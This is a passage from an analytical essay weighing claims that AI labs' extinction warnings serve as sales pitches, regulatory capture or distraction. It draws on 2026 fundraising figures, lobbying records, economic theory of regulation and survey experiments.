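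Warnings should matter most when people cannot check the product. A company deciding whether to pay for Claude can try it on its own work for a week, and will learn far more from that than from anyone's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. An investor in a lab that has nothing to sell yet can rely only on what the lab says about its future technology. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that uncertainty about a future human-level AI helps sustain speculation in venture capital because fiction is "far easier to mobilise than facts". If that is right, the hype argument fits the labs' early years better than it fits 2026.

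Fear can also raise money in a second way, which critics often confuse with the first. A founder can say that someone will build this dangerous technology, so careful people should build it first. The danger then makes the founder's company seem necessary, even to listeners who aren't impressed by any product. Richard Seymour, a British socialist author, notes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's first backers, talked constantly about the threat. This is probably the clearest case of fear of AI bringing in money, and the people who gave the money appear to have shared the fear.

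### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism of technology that "both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, a critic who warns that a new gadget will control everyone's mind has accepted the manufacturer's claim that the gadget works, and helps to spread it.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) uses the term in this original sense when discussing software that is supposed to read people's emotions. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, a worry that assumes the software has remarkable abilities. Campaigners then persuaded lawmakers to look at the harm it was already doing. The critics who worried about manipulation had nothing to sell, but they had mistakenly believed the marketing.

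Writers have since extended the term "criti-hype" to the companies themselves. Introducing a podcast episode with Vinsel, Vice admitted that its own technology desk was fond of criti-hype, then added that talk of ruin is what people tell you "when they're selling something". By September 2026 Seymour was applying the term to an industry that says its own product could wipe out humanity. Here the company makes both the inflated claim and the alarming criticism, so it doesn't need to fool an outside critic.

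Some writers still use the idea in the older way, whether or not they use the word. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Scherer complains that even Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime opponent of Silicon Valley, repeats the industry's story. Sanders's office reported that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years, a figure his staff got by asking ChatGPT.

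That is an embarrassing source, but the charge of criti-hype also assumes that the claims about AI's power are inflated. Scherer defends this assumption by arguing that language models cannot do reliable work and have not raised productivity. His evidence, including a 2025 study in which AI slowed programmers down, describes much weaker systems than those now on sale. If a claim about AI's power is accurate, a critic who repeats it is well informed. The label applies only if the claims are inflated, so using it cannot settle whether they are.

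Leigh Phillips made a related objection a day after Seymour's essay, in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips grants that the suspicion is reasonable after the expensive hype over cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that earlier predictions of doom did not come true. But Phillips points out that the wolf in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" was real, and that the false alarms were harmful because they made people slower to respond when it came.

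### Deceit and convenient sincerity

In the strong version of the hype argument, the labs do not believe in the danger and exaggerate it to make money. In the weak version, people at the labs believe what they say, but their beliefs spread, and the believers prosper, because the beliefs happen to be good for business.

Seymour has expressed both views. Just after Coxon's resignation, he wrote on X that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" and that "techbros" had spent more than a decade on such claims "as a PR game". In his Jacobin essay a week later, he did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, though he may still think their employers are playing a game. He argued that such a warning presents the speaker's work as supremely important and in need of enormous investment, whatever the speaker intends. He also argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat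 does, but this is an objection to the warning's truth, and he could be wrong about it and still be right that such warnings help attract investment.

The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx sounds closer to the strong version. The headline of Marx (2026), *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, goes on to give profit as the motive, and the subtitle says that stories of rogue AI "impress potential investors". Newport leaves open whether the labs believe their warnings, but says that those that don't are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of a few large stockholders. Serazio's version is the weakest and the easiest to defend. He thinks the warnings can be advertising, "intentional or not", even if the risks are real.

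Timing is a problem for the strong version of this argument, which treats the warnings as deliberate deception, because Altman and Amodei were both talking about AI's dangers years before their companies had anything to sell. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) defends Musk on similar grounds, noting that he gave $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial two years before critics accused him of raising the alarm to increase sales. Researchers who don't work for a frontier lab, such as Yoshua Bengio, share the fear. Coxon also reported that executives are more frightened in private than in public, which is the opposite of what one would usually expect from deceivers.

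None of this shows that every warning is honest. But anyone who alleges deliberate deceit should have direct evidence, such as an internal memo in which an executive dismisses the danger. The critics of September 2026 relied mostly on the companies' motives.

The founders' early sincerity does much less to rebut the weak version, which predicts it. Suppose fifty founders hold different views about the future of AI, and investors give most of their money to the few whose views make AI sound like the most important invention in history. A decade later, those few run the big companies and still believe what they believed at the start. None of them lied, but investors' choices determined which beliefs reached the public. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists the benefits that critics attribute to extinction talk, including publicity and investment, and warns that well-meaning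 academics outside the companies may unintentionally promote corporate interests.

The weak version is hard to test because almost any behavior seems to fit it. One reader replied to Newport that fossil-fuel companies had known about grave risks from their products and worked hard to hide them. Another answered that AI companies do the opposite "for presumably the same goal", a higher share price. If hiding a danger and announcing it both count as evidence of greed, greed does not explain why AI companies announce it. A testable version has to make a prediction, such as that labs that warn will raise more money than equally capable labs that do not, or that investors will pay more after a warning than before it.

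### Valuations after the September warnings

Critics often point to the order of events. QOSHE's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (May 2026) observes that companies like Anthropic regularly warn about AI and "then rake in tens of billions of dollars". But the leading labs issue warnings and raise money so often that nearly every funding round follows a warning.

It is also unclear whether extinction warnings contributed to the investment boom of 2023. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold that year, to $25.2 billion, while the pause letter and the extinction statement were in the news. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, write that there is "no evidence" that talk of extinction caused the increase. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT, released in late 2022, caused both the investment and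 the fear. That is more plausible than fear causing the investment, since investors had just seen a product that people wanted. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, so the paper is not disinterested either.

The autumn of 2026 gives a slightly better test, because Coxon's thread reached an unusually large audience just as both companies were preparing to raise money. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported in September that OpenAI was in early talks about a private round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, after Altman had ruled out a stock-market listing that year. Eight days after the thread, investors were offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion and OpenAI wanted $1.5 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*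 (2026) reports that investor interest fell short and that by December OpenAI had cut its target from $30 billion at a minimum valuation of $1.4 trillion to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

On November 10, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of up to $1.02 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). Nine days later it sold $81.3 billion of shares, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Further sales and a private placement had brought the total to about $119.5 billion by the time the offering closed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts the implied valuation at about $1.5 trillion, well above the November goal but a quarter below the $2 trillion that people had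 once expected.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What the figure is | Valuation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mid-September | OpenAI | investors' offer | $1.2 trillion | Dina |
| mid-September | OpenAI | what the company wanted | $1.5 trillion | Dina |
| November 10 | Anthropic | upper end of its goal | $1.02 trillion | The Straits Times |
| November 19 | Anthropic | implied by the share sale | about $1.5 trillion | EconoTimes |
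| December 1 | OpenAI | revised target | $1.25 trillion | EconoTimes |

(These outlets may not count shares in the same way, so small differences mean little.)

Skeptics can point out that the most widely read extinction warning yet did not stop the company it concerned from completing the largest share sale on record ten weeks later. But if such warnings excite investors, it is surprising that OpenAI had to lower its price during the same ten weeks and that Anthropic fell short of the earlier $2 trillion figure. Other causes are enough to explain both results. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, against Anthropic's $17 billion, and its annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to the end of November. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that US share indexes were also at seven-month lows on the day Anthropic began trading.

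Two accounts of why people invest in AI companies do not depend on the risk of extinction. Investors' own stated reasons were ordinary. The Straits Times lists rapid growth in demand for Claude as the attraction, and heavy spending, debt, regulation and doubtful profits as the worries. Anthropic cautioned buyers about safety risks, among other things. Cory Doctorow, a writer hostile to the industry, gives a different account. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he says the companies promise investors AI "that can do your job", so that an employer can fire you and split your salary with the AI company.

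A defender of the hype argument can reply that present sales do not explain the $1.5 trillion price, which is about 22 times the $68 billion that four quarters like Anthropic's third would bring in. Serazio asks what "all that capital" could be paying for if not a technology far more powerful than today's. He is right that buyers at that price must expect such a technology, but they could have got that belief from the growth figures. Anthropic says its typical customer now spends about nine times as much as a year ago, which is a more direct reason for optimism than a researcher's estimate that everyone may die.

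### What market studies have measured

An event study could separate these explanations. Economists compare a share's return in the days around an announcement with the return expected from the rest of the market's movements, and treat the difference as the effect of the news. There appears to be no event study of extinction warnings, perhaps partly because Anthropic had no publicly traded shares until November 19 and OpenAI still has none.

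Research offers only indirect evidence on whether warnings raise money or sell products. In *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, Campos-Martins (2024) looked for days when the shares of major American AI companies became volatile together and other industries' shares did not. These shocks coincided with acquisitions, new products, new versions and regulation, but warnings are not listed among them. That is mild evidence that warnings had not moved the industry's share prices much by 2024, although the method detects sudden jumps in volatility and would miss a slow rise in enthusiasm.

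In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025, including one whose headline mentioned a "godfather of AI" and his fear of human extinction. She used software to sort the articles into topics, matched these to seven categories of risk, and tested whether investors demand higher returns from companies whose shares move with each kind of news. Only the misinformation category had a reliable effect, about half a percentage point a month, and its peaks mostly reflected news about AI regulation. No topic matched the category for failures of AI systems, where extinction would belong, so she did not test it.

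Other studies look at model releases. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) found that in the two weeks after ChatGPT came out, companies with poor social responsibility scores did 4 percentage points worse than those with good scores, mainly because of concerns about data privacy. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also measures market movements around releases. A release gives investors a product to judge, so neither study shows how they react to a warning alone.

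The closest thing to a natural experiment came in April 2026, when Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview model was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Capital Brief called this "a lovely piece of marketing copy". Shares in established software and security companies fell sharply, and CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* attributes the fall to fear that AI would disrupt their business. Investors did infer commercial power from a dangerous ability, as they should if the hype argument is right. But Anthropic had announced thousands of newly discovered flaws along with the danger, and investors were not reacting to a risk of human extinction.

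Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, economists can measure how the price responds to the company's next warning. They will need to study several warnings, because the price is very volatile. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day, were at roughly $82 by November 24, and passed $110 on December 1, around the time they joined an index of very large companies. A rise of a third in a week for a reason like joining an index would hide the effect of almost any warning published that week.

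### Companies that do not warn

Companies whose leaders dismiss the danger have not struggled to attract money, which suggests that warnings are not an important source of it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told The New Yorker in 2023 that he had never once worried about the technology. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving. Shares in both companies also beat the S&P 500 over those two years.

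This shows that a company can profit enormously from AI without frightening anyone, but it is weaker evidence that the labs gain nothing from fear. Meta and Microsoft already made huge profits from advertising and software, while a young lab has to persuade outsiders to pay for its computers. Nvidia sells chips to most of the labs, so it would benefit from any excitement they create, even if Huang never adds to it.

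OpenAI and Anthropic resemble each other more closely, and Anthropic, which has the gloomier reputation, now has the higher quarterly revenue and valuation. With only two companies to compare, many other differences could explain Anthropic's lead. Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on language model APIs, nearly twice OpenAI's share, and businesses can compare the models for themselves.

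Altman's history is more informative because it follows one company over time. He talked about extinction less as OpenAI grew and its valuation climbed. In November 2023 he said he did not think we were all going to go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the "Intelligence Age" does not mention the possibility. This shift would be surprising if fear were his best sales pitch. A critic could answer that he used fear to get started and dropped it once revenue made it unnecessary, which also fits the facts. Either way, the record suggests that a lab with billions in sales does not need extinction warnings to raise capital.

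Hubinger's warning probably did not frighten some of Anthropic's largest new investors into buying shares. The $26 billion private placement went to seven technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, whose leaders had played down the danger. Most of the seven sell chips or computing power to Anthropic, or supply companies that do, so they had a more obvious reason to want it well funded.

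### Recruitment

Extinction warnings may help a lab more with hiring than with fundraising. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone has a reason to work at the company that seems to take the risk most seriously. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had taken second place to products, joined Anthropic the same month. This is the same careful-builder argument made to employees, and it works only on people who already believe in the danger.

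Nobody seems to have measured how many recruits the warnings bring in, and money is an obvious alternative reason for people to join. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Meta, which isn't known for such warnings, hired researchers away from OpenAI in 2025 by offering them very high pay. Recruits who worry about the danger may also be more likely to leave, as Coxon's quick departure from Anthropic suggests.

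## How a warning could shape regulation and public attention

A warning can help a company even if it impresses no investors, as long as it leads governments to adopt rules that hurt the company's rivals more than the company itself. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules it must follow to serve its own interests. Critics also make the distraction argument, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. A lab that uses fear to burden its rivals should ask for strict rules, but one that uses it as a distraction should want lawmakers to delay rules about the products it sells today.

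### Why an industry might want regulation

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mostly for the industry's benefit rather than to protect the public. An industry with political influence could ask for cash subsidies, but these attract newcomers who take a share. Rules that keep newcomers out protect profits for longer. Stigler pointed out that the board that licensed American airlines had not allowed any new trunk lines since 1938.

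Industries also seek rules against substitutes. When trucks began to take freight from the railroads, Texas and Louisiana limited loads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Stigler compared truck weight limits across the states in the early 1930s and found that they tended to be higher where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads made longer hauls and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. The first two reasons are private interests and the third is a sensible public concern about damage to roads, so the same rule can serve both a lobby and the public.

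Later economists have softened the theory. A review in ProMarket says Stigler overclaimed, and Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version by economist Sam Peltzman. Rules that make people safer can still drive out small firms. For example, having to prove that a new drug is safe costs a small inventor proportionally more than a large drug company.

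Stigler's account gives fear no special role, but *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting laws entrench the companies already in the market. On this view, a company that spreads fear speeds up legislation that it can expect to benefit from.

### The charge against the labs

In late October 2023, Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him as saying that these companies were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", which had become "a weapon for lobbyists". Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) describes the public quarrel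 that followed.

In an October 29, 2023 post reproduced by DailyAI, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He accused Hinton and Bengio instead of "giving ammunition" to people who wanted a ban on open AI research. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they sold illegal liquor. Such an alliance is just as effective when everyone who joins for moral reasons is sincere.

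The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, on October 14, 2025. Replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming startups. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei rejected the charge and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company.

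People who accuse the labs of seeking regulatory capture have interests too. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, question the sincerity of corporate figures, including LeCun, whose accusations of capture serve their own companies. Meta, where LeCun worked, was giving its models away at the time and stood to lose from rules against open release. Sacks was a venture capitalist before joining the government. These interests are a reason to check the accusers' claims against what the labs have done, but not to dismiss the claims.

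Wei and colleagues count industry influence on a policy as regulatory capture only if the policy harms the public interest. An accusation of capture therefore depends partly on whether the danger is real. If AI could kill everyone, requiring an expensive test may be good policy even if it also discourages competitors.

### What the labs lobbied for

Altman gave critics their best early evidence in May 2023, when he asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. Congress was nowhere near passing such a law. But the next month Time reported that OpenAI had earlier lobbied the European Union, whose AI Act was already well advanced, not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high-risk" under the act.

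A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, provided a clearer test. It would have required developers of very expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes and let the state sue those that did not. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked legislators to remove some of the powers that would let the state act before any harm occurred, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

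| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | opposed it | sought a weaker version, then gave cautious support |
| SB 53 (2025) | asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | endorsed it |
| Federal law that overrides state AI laws | requested it in March 2025 | opposes it unless Congress passes strong rules of its own |
| Blocking a dangerous model's release (2026 proposals) | its proposed evaluator could not do this | government should have a way to do this |

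OpenAI opposed the strictest bill that reached a governor's desk, which doesn't fit well with Ng's theory that companies want strict rules to crush their rivals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most of what OpenAI's June 2026 proposal needs to work does not exist yet, and that policymakers will have to build much of it.

The record better fits another kind of capture, in which an industry keeps rules weak. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts, who worried mainly that AI companies would obtain no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with lopsided priorities. In 15 of the interviews, they brought up agenda-setting, including companies' promotion of anti-regulation narratives. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reviewed state laws up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal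 Framework*. It found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that match what the industry already does became law.

Political donations show the same division between OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) identifies OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that favors industry-friendly rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The two groups want different laws, so these donations cannot be part of a joint campaign for strict regulation.

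Sacks's accusation therefore fits Anthropic better than the industry as a whole. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company had helped to pass SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. He now wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model.

### Who would pay

The legislative proposal that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay is less strict than the comparison with aviation implies. It offers lawmakers several options and says they could begin with a lighter approach. In one version, the agency could act only by suing the developer for one of a short list of violations.

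The proposal covers only companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup below both financial limits would be exempt. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, from July 2025, also exempted startups, and SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

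These exemptions are strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants to regulate startups out of existence. They are weaker evidence against Stigler's view of regulation, because he observed that politics tends to favor small firms even when large ones want the regulation. When the US government rationed imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%.

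Still, the rules could favor the biggest companies over those just large enough to fall under them. Suppose testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year. A company that spends $1 billion on research would pay 2% of that budget, while one that spends $20 billion would pay 0.1%. This gives the larger company an advantage, but probably a small one compared with the cost of chips.

Open models are the harder case because people who download them can remove their safeguards, often with very little computing power, as Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A lab that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block it. Anthropic's proposal would have the agency judge a model together with its safeguards, so a large company that gives its models away could fail even if a closed competitor with an equally capable model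 passed. Small firms that build products on those free models would suffer too, despite being exempt.

That result would help Anthropic, which sells closed models, but it would also be right if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. As with the truck weight limits, the rule has a private beneficiary and a plausible public purpose, and a person's view of the danger will largely determine which seems more important. LeCun's later claim that Amodei wants open models banned goes further than this text.

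By July 2026 the heads of all three leading labs had published plans for outside testing. Axios reports that Hassabis wanted a body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, funded by industry and supervised by government, while Altman wanted an international forum to certify countries and companies. Axios notes that the labs already have the lawyers and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder.

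Hassabis's plan carries an extra risk, because a regulator that depends on the companies for money has a reason to keep them happy. Anthropic's proposal describes a related problem, "evaluator shopping", in which developers hire the least demanding tester. Anthropic suggests that a government agency could rate the testers and assign the best ones to developers at random.

### The 2026 access arrangement

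President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare argues that the arrangement became a licensing system in practice. If fear of AI were helping the labs capture their regulator, the labs should have been the first to benefit.

Anthropic and OpenAI were the first companies Washington restricted. According to Axios, it intervened twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Amodei's June 10 essay had presented Mythos as the "emblematic example" of the danger, and the government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model two days later. Each intervention gave customers a reason to try a competitor, possibly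 including the makers of Chinese models that anyone can download. The government benefited most clearly, because it gained influence over when companies release their products.

The large labs could still benefit later. Case-by-case decisions favor companies that can keep staff in Washington and stay on good terms with officials. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats companies alike. In his essay, Amodei asked for protection against "political favoritism", which is understandable because the White House's AI czar had publicly attacked his company eight months earlier.

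### A limit on how capable AI may become

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI had already suggested an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

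An agreement like this needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, assigns a probability to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that always gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. The labs might, for example, agree not to go below a certain perplexity on a fixed set of texts until they had shown that their safeguards worked.

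Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit based on it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. This training can make a model much better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

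A limit on AI ability holds back the leaders first and gives everyone else time to catch up, so the proposal does not look like a typical attempt to keep out competitors. But leading sellers who agree not to improve a product too quickly also save some of the cost of competing, which is why competition authorities distrust such agreements. If smaller labs did catch up, the leaders would have a strong reason to ask governments to impose the limit on everyone.

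Both companies' positions are also convenient for them. OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic in quarterly revenue and might welcome a slower race, while Anthropic has less reason to want one. But Kaplan's technical objections don't depend on his motives, because other labs can check whether reinforcement learning improves their models without lowering perplexity.

### The tobacco comparison

The distraction argument became prominent soon after the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023. The next month, *Nature* ran an editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

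In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, compares AI companies with older industries. In December 1953, he recounts, the heads of several American cigarette companies met to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to call for more research instead of fighting the findings directly, and other industries copied them. Even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of disaster. AI executives, by contrast, announce that their products might end civilization. Kayser-Bril thinks this makes discrimination, deepfakes and other current problems look small, and lets the companies argue that only they can control what they have built.

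Kayser-Bril's main example is the AI Act, which the European Union was still negotiating in 2023. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement that September and then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. He says she later pushed to weaken much of the Act. He thinks the executives probably saw that the story worked and kept telling it, rather than following a secret plan.

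The contrast with tobacco is accurate, but it can support the opposite conclusion. Cigarette companies denied that smoking was dangerous because admitting it would have invited regulation, lawsuits and lost customers. An AI company that warns of extinction takes on those same risks, so warning makes sense as a strategy only if rules about future catastrophes cost the company less than rules about present harms, or are easier to postpone.

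The history of the EU's AI Act doesn't fit this argument well. The European Commission's 2021 draft had no special rules for general-purpose models. The final law of 2024 added them, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", and kept the rules on discrimination in areas such as hiring. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, neither known for warning about extinction, were among those who pushed hardest to weaken the new duties. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules for high-risk systems, it cited the burden on business and the lack of technical standards.

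### An inverted moral panic

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) combine the distraction argument with the charge of regulatory capture. They start with the sociologist Stanley Cohen's theory of moral panics, in which the press and the authorities exaggerate the threat from some group, often a marginalized one, and the public demands action against it. They argue that the alarm about AI comes mainly from the people who sell the technology and is aimed at a fictional version of their own software.

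Critics describe two ways extinction warnings help the companies that issue them. Debate about a machine that might escape human control pushes aside questions about electricity, water, labor and who owns the data. It also presents political conflicts as engineering problems, which makes engineers at the labs seem like the right people to solve them. Luccioni and LaCroix add that licensing and similar rules could favor the largest labs, depending on how lawmakers design them.

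Like "criti-hype", the term "moral panic" assumes that people are exaggerating, which is the point in dispute. Luccioni and LaCroix's own evidence also weakens their claim that extinction talk displaces attention from present harms. They report that opposition to data centers became one of the most bipartisan issues in the November 2026 midterm elections, and that places from San Francisco to Thailand have halted construction. This happened while Coxon's warning was reaching more people than any before it. Extinction talk may have made the protests vaguer, as Luccioni and LaCroix believe, but it evidently did not stop people from noticing how data centers affect their electricity supply.

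### Testing distraction on the public

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterward.

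Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, one about AI's immediate harms and one about its benefits. A fourth group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

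The extinction headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, ratings of immediate harms should fall at the same time.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
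|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them | first | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause them | third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's ability to cause them | third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

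(A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines really made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they tested many hypotheses, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05.)

Six of the seven estimates point toward more concern about immediate harms, although only one is statistically reliable. The exception is a 0.42-point drop in perceived impact, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. On its own, this drop would be decent evidence of distraction, but the larger third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction.

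The claim in the paper's title that the narratives "do not distract" is a little stronger than the evidence. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, and in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. That weaker claim is well supported. People in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

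### Legislators and newsrooms

The experiments cannot show what happens when attention is limited. A participant can rate both dangers 9 out of 10, but a committee that has time for ten hearings and holds six on extinction has only four left for everything else. Space on a front page is limited too. The group that saw no headlines is also an imperfect comparison, because critics worry that a story about extinction will replace one about discrimination. Participants answered after reading five short items, which is very different from years of meetings with lobbyists.

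*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the claim that warnings distract individuals, but leaves open how warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave out documented harms.

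Testing whether a prominent warning changed regulation or public attention would require counts of hearings, bills, enforcement cases and news stories before and after it, and an estimate of what would have happened without it. Surveys can help a little. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* compares answers from 2022 and 2023, before and after the subject became prominent, but a change between those years could have many causes.

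There is little sign so far that warnings about extinction have crowded other subjects out of AI legislation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came five months after the extinction statement, and it covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as the most powerful models. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots that included protections for children. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025, many of them about present problems such as deepfakes. More might have passed without the warnings about extinction. But legislators can also use alarm about one danger to pass rules about another. Amodei's essay, which critics could easily call a distraction, came with a separate policy framework on job losses.

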